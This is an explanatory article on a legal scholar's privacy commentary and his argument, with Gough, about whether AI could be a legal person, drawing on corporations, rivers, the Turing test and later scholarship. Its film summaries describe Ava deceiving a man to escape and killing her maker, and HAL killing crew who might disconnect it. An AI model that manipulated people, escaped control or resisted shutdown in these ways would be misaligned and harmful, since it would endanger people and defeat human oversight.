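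### Writing for general readers

Arnold has often written in The Conversation about the personal data that governments hold. His article of 15 March 2017 followed a controversy over ministers' use of information that people had given to the human services and veterans' affairs departments. According to the TJ Ryan Foundation, he called for prompt reform to stop governments bullying people by publishing their personal details. He wrote that people give the state information to claim their entitlements, and trust it not to "dox" them (expose their private details).

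Arnold also wrote "My Health Record: the case for opting out" with Katharine Kemp and David Vaile of the University of New South Wales. The federal government was then about to create an online health record for everyone who did not opt out. The Australian Privacy Foundation reposted the piece.

On 16 September 2020, Arnold criticised a bill to let federal agencies share data more widely. He warned that information could pass freely between any "accredited" bodies and, according to The Conversation's summary, called the proposal "more arrogant than it is effective". Parliament passed a version with extra safeguards in 2022. Salinger Privacy thought one of these safeguards would backfire. It bars recipients from re-identifying people in anonymised data, even when they need to identify them, for instance to send help after a disaster. Agencies might therefore stop anonymising data before sending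 it.

The University of Canberra's records list his other commentary mostly by headline. On 26 September 2022, four days after Optus disclosed the breach, he featured in Crikey, an Australian news site, under the headline "It's too late to undo the Optus hack". In an article dated 17 February 2023, he said that the government's review of the Privacy Act had "some strong recommendations" and called for more to follow. In October 2025 he featured in coverage of government agencies' growing vulnerability to cyber attacks.

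He also wrote two chapters for a free legal handbook on AustLII, both current to February 2022. In *Introduction to Privacy* (2022), Arnold calls privacy an aspect of human dignity that Australian law protects only weakly. In *Making Sense of Privacy Law in the ACT* (2022), he answers the claim that privacy is a modern invention by pointing to old sayings such as "a man's home is his castle". He also disputes an unnamed law professor's dismissal of the right to privacy as an indulgence of the "woolly-minded" middle class. Arnold returned to the remark in "Into the breach", observing that the professor had sensibly chosen not to publish his own personal data online or walk naked through Melbourne at rush hour.

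## Whether an AI could be a legal person

Privacy law protects persons, and Arnold, whose doctorate was on legal identity, has also written about what counts as a person. In *Turing's People*, Arnold and Gough (2017) use feature films to ask whether an artificial intelligence could be a legal person, which is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. They conclude that a machine does not become a legal person by behaving like a person. But they have some sympathy for the view that the law should, on principle, recognise any entity with a mind, including animals.

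### Companies, ships and a river

A legal person need not be human. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its shareholders are not liable for its debts. Under maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship, and a court can hold the ship until the claim is paid, even if the owner is abroad. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the Crown and one by the river's Māori tribes.

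Many humans have had limited legal personhood or none. Slaveholding societies treated enslaved people as property. For centuries a married woman in England could not own most kinds of property or sue in her own name. In the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, the former US judge Katherine Forrest calls personhood "mutable" and points out that American law has never had a single definition of it.

Arnold and Gough infer from such cases that personhood rests on convention and convenience. It has not depended on having a mind, since companies are legal persons without minds of their own and enslaved people, who plainly had minds, were denied personhood. Convenience explains a good deal. In *Evolving Conceptions of Legal Personhood*, Kotzmann, Stonebridge and Christiaenssen say rivers and other natural features were recognised because ordinary environmental law had failed to protect them. But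 the Whanganui law also settled a long-running Māori claim and drew on a Māori understanding of the river as a living whole, so convenience was not the only reason for it.

*Is the Zombie My Neighbour?* (2016), which Arnold wrote a year earlier, approaches the subject through zombies. The title refers to a 1932 judgment in which Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone their actions closely affect. A zombie is a useful test case because it has a human body and moves about, but is dead. An AI presents roughly the opposite problem, because it might think but has never had a human body. Arnold uses the zombie to ask who has the authority to decide that something is a legal person, and by what criteria. He draws on the law of death and on philosophers such as John Rawls and Martha Nussbaum.

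### The Turing test and Judith Butler

The Turing of the title is Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the parlour version, a man and a woman in another room answer written questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which. Turing imagined a machine taking one of their places, and asked whether the interrogator would then be wrong as often as before. He described a series of such tests, according to Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*. In the popular version, somebody talks to an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine.

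Arnold and Gough combine the test with an idea from the American philosopher Judith Butler. Butler argued that people produce gender by repeating acts that others recognise, rather than expressing an inner fact through their behaviour. Arnold and Gough are interested in machines that "perform as 'human'", and Butler's idea might help the case for treating such a machine as a person. If identity consists of a performance that other people accept, a machine that performs well enough seems to qualify.

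The law, however, does not grant personhood for a convincing performance. A company does not have to hold a conversation to be registered. A man who impersonates a doctor well enough to fool his patients is still not a doctor, and is probably committing an offence, as Arnold knew from his work on identity crime. Butler's idea still helps explain legal persons, since a company exists because other people keep registering it, signing for it and suing it. However well an AI performed, it could become a legal person only if a court or parliament took part.

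Arnold and Gough's "no" therefore leaves open whether an AI could ever be a legal person. If personhood rests on convention, a parliament could confer it on any machine, including a chatbot.

### Ava and HAL

In the film *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the founder of a technology company, invites Caleb, a young programmer, to assess Ava, a robot with a human face and a visibly mechanical body. Unlike the judge in Turing's game, Caleb knows from the start that Ava is a machine. Nathan wants to find out whether Caleb will come to believe that she is conscious anyway. Ava wins Caleb's affection and persuades him to help her escape. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house and disappears into a crowd.

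By then Ava passes for human, but her legal position has not changed since the first scene. She cannot rent a flat or open a bank account, and she belongs to whoever inherits Nathan's property. She has not committed murder, because only a legal person can commit a crime. Nathan also committed no crime against her when he locked her up. A court would ask only whether he, his company or Caleb was at fault for the deaths.

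This is much less comfortable in principle. If Ava has a mind, Nathan has been keeping a slave, and the law's failure to protect her resembles its past failure to protect enslaved humans. Arnold and Gough's sympathy for extending personhood is easiest to understand here. It also shares something with Arnold's later Kantian argument about genetic data, that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

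HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a harder case for sympathy because it has a calm voice and a red camera lens but no face. It kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. The surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, then removes its memory modules while it tells him that it is afraid. Under current law he is switching off faulty equipment, but if HAL were a person, he would be killing someone and would need to plead self-defence. Early in the film, an interviewer asks Bowman whether HAL has feelings. He replies that it acts as if it does, because its makers programmed it that way to make it easier to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

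Films are a risky source of intuitions about AI personhood because human actors play Ava and voice HAL, and the audience responds to a real person's face or voice. Arnold and Gough also discuss *WarGames*, *Forbidden Planet*, *RoboCop*, *AI* and two of the *Alien* films, and they concede that popular culture has "an uncertain grasp of legal personhood". They use it anyway because many people get their ideas about persons, and therefore about law, from the cinema.

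The article's remarks on what AI can do are now mainly of historical interest. Arnold and Gough described AI as pervasive but "under-recognised" in daily life, which was fair in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. At that time, people saw machines that could talk fluently about anything only in films. Bowman's answer now applies to products that people use every day.

### Whether behaviour is evidence of a mind

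Passing the Turing test does not prove that a machine has a mind. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) examined the claim that a machine that passed would have human-like intelligence. But behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about most other minds, and the law already relies on it for animals. Temple Law School's *AI Welfare and the Law* explains that animal welfare laws protect animals because of observable signs such as responses to pain, without treating them as rights holders.

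The same signs are weaker evidence in a chatbot, because developers train chatbots on human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is conscious. If it would claim to have feelings 90% of the time whether or not it was conscious, the claim should leave the estimate at 10%. If a conscious chatbot would make the claim 90% of the time and an unconscious one only 30%, the estimate should rise to 25%. A dog's yelp when someone treads on its paw is far better evidence, because the dog did not learn to yelp from descriptions of pain and its nervous system is much like ours.

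Examining an AI's internal workings might help determine whether it is conscious, but only with an agreed theory of what to look for. In *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?*, Horgan quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that some leading theories imply that conscious AI is close, while others imply that nothing like present AI could ever be conscious. Schwitzgebel finds both views plausible and expects people will soon live among "debatably conscious" systems.

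This is a serious problem for a rule that would make any entity with a mind a legal person, because a court would have to decide which entities have minds. The word "mind" also covers several capacities. Ava clearly plans, but planning does not show that she can suffer, and the usual argument for protecting animals is that they can suffer. A principle that includes animals could not rely on the Turing test, which a mouse would fail. It would need a test based on feeling, and fluent conversation is poor evidence of feeling.

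In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel (2025) objects to basing AI rights on each machine's individual characteristics, because he thinks this is the main threat to human status. For example, if rights depended on mental ability, a very capable machine might seem to have a better claim to them than a newborn baby. Fasel would instead base any rights for AI on the group a machine belongs to, which he calls its "quasi species". This would protect the baby, who belongs to the human species. But someone would still have to decide which quasi species qualify, presumably in part by considering their members' minds.

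### Whether companies are a precedent

Another argument for AI personhood is that a company can be a legal person without having a mind, so an AI may not need one either. The idea has gained some political support. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, and that several campaign groups have pushed similar ideas for years.

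In 2017, the year of Arnold and Gough's article, the European Parliament passed a resolution suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning it.

In practice, the European idea could leave injured people without full compensation. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who wins A$500,000 in damages. If the robot is the responsible person and has A$20,000 in its account, the pedestrian gets only that amount, and the manufacturer may pay nothing. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but a parliament can require manufacturers to insure their robots without making the robots persons.

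Arnold and Gough's other examples also depend on humans in ways that an independent AI might not. A company has directors, whom a court can fine, disqualify or jail. Holding a ship puts pressure on its owner, who wants it back because it is valuable. An AI program is easy to copy, so seizing one copy would put little pressure on anybody. Copying also makes it unclear how many persons there are. HAL and its identical twin on Earth disagree about whether a part is faulty, and it isn't obvious whether a court should count them as one person or two.

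The computer scientist Joanna Bryson regards copying as a danger to democracy. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) argues that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". A rich owner could create as many persons as they could afford. Bryson also makes the much bolder claim that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, but the objection about copying doesn't depend on it.

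Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, accepts that most legal systems could create a new category of person for AI. He thinks the usual arguments, which compare AI with companies or point to its growing resemblance to humans, fail to show that they should. He would keep responsibility with users, owners and manufacturers. Arnold and Gough would probably agree that the law could create such a category. They are more open to personhood on principle, but his arguments about responsibility are stronger for today's systems, whose makers and owners are easy to find and able to pay.

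The company comparison also gives little support to Arnold and Gough's own principle. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that lawyers distinguish "fictional" persons, such as corporations, from "non-fictional" persons, who are individual human beings. They consider whether some advanced AI systems should have fictional persons attached to them, with rights that the law could restrict. That might be convenient for people who deal with an AI, but it would do little for an AI that could suffer, since an AI in Ava's position would need protection from Nathan more than the power to sign contracts.

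Even so, a fictional person's rights can grow once the law has created it. Ehrett (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that American lawyers could build a case for AI personhood on the rights that business corporations already have, because law develops by analogy.

### The case against robot rights

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk make a deeper objection in *Robot rights?* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2020. They deny that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights or be refused them. In their view, being human means having a lived, bodily experience within a web of social practices, and robots are tools that humans use within that life. They also reject the suggestion that robots should be our slaves, because only the kind of being that could have rights could be a slave. They believe animals are that kind of being, so they would accept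 half of Arnold and Gough's principle.

They concede that if engineers could build a machine with a mind like ours, we would have no reason to refuse it our rights, but they reject the assumption that this is possible. It is not clear why a machine with a body and a long social history could never have experiences of its own, and their account of human life does not rule it out. On this point, Arnold and Gough's conditional position, that a machine's mind would matter if it had one, seems safer.

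Birhane and van Dijk are more convincing about priorities. They complain that robot rights distract from the harm AI already does to people through biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy, and that the people who design and sell the machines avoid responsibility for it. It is possible to worry about both future machines and present workers, but a company has an obvious interest in calling its product an independent agent when something goes wrong.

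### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI systems are not legal persons, and Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare them "nonsentient entities" and bar them from any form of personhood, according to *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026). In April 2026 similar bills were before legislatures in Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. Terjesen and Ryall support these bills, which they say draw a necessary line. The Idaho and Utah laws also exclude animals and natural features, so neither state could make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui, without changing its law.

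These laws fit Arnold and Gough's account of personhood as convention well. A legislature can decide who may sue or own property, and a later one can reverse that decision. But legislation cannot make a machine nonsentient, so the Ohio wording is best read as an instruction to courts.

These conventions can look arbitrary when compared. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the *California Law Review*, points out that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Some supporters of such laws argue from what an embryo could become, and some people predict that AI too will come to share human characteristics. The two cases differ because an embryo grows into a particular human being, whereas developers usually replace an AI model with a new one. Still, the comparison shows that these legislatures were not applying a single test of mental capacity.

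### Arnold's own statements about AI

Arnold seems to have said little in public about how governments should regulate AI, although The Conversation lists AI and robotics among his strong interests. His blog often covers the subject, but mostly by quoting other people. In *Robot Rights?*, Arnold (2025) reproduces a long passage from Birhane and van Dijk without comment. In a single November post, Arnold (2024) quoted both a paper against robot rights and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long and colleagues, so his choice of extracts does not show his own opinion. His February 2026 posts on AI safety and on "personhoods" likewise open with an international report and an article about cultural heritage, respectively.

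In an earlier post from August 2018, *Robot Love and AI Personhood*, Arnold (2018) put the abstract of his own "Turing's People" after an extract from Margaret Ryznar, an American legal scholar who asks how family law would deal with marriages between humans and robots. Her example is Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen. Arnold later wrote about film and AI again, this time alone, in a book chapter, *Ex silico*.

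His clearest statements in his own voice come from June 2019, when he spoke on a public panel. The University of Canberra's *The Human Cost of Robots* (2019) described him as a lawyer examining the legal consequences of AI, and one of the advertised questions was who is responsible if a robot commits a crime. In The Canberra Times' *Getting by in a robot's world*, he said that automation lets big companies "obfuscate more and more responsibility". He also expected job losses, and objected when people played these down by saying robots would take only menial work, because "some people like the menial jobs".

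Arnold told the newspaper that the law had also been slow to catch up with the steam engine, and that Australia must not wait another 30 years to decide whether an AI would have human rights. He thought the Australian Capital Territory should start early, since it already had human rights legislation and was about to recognise animals as sentient. That legislation, the Human Rights Act 2004, gives human rights only to individuals. A company is a legal person but has none, so making an AI a legal person in the Territory would not by itself give it any.
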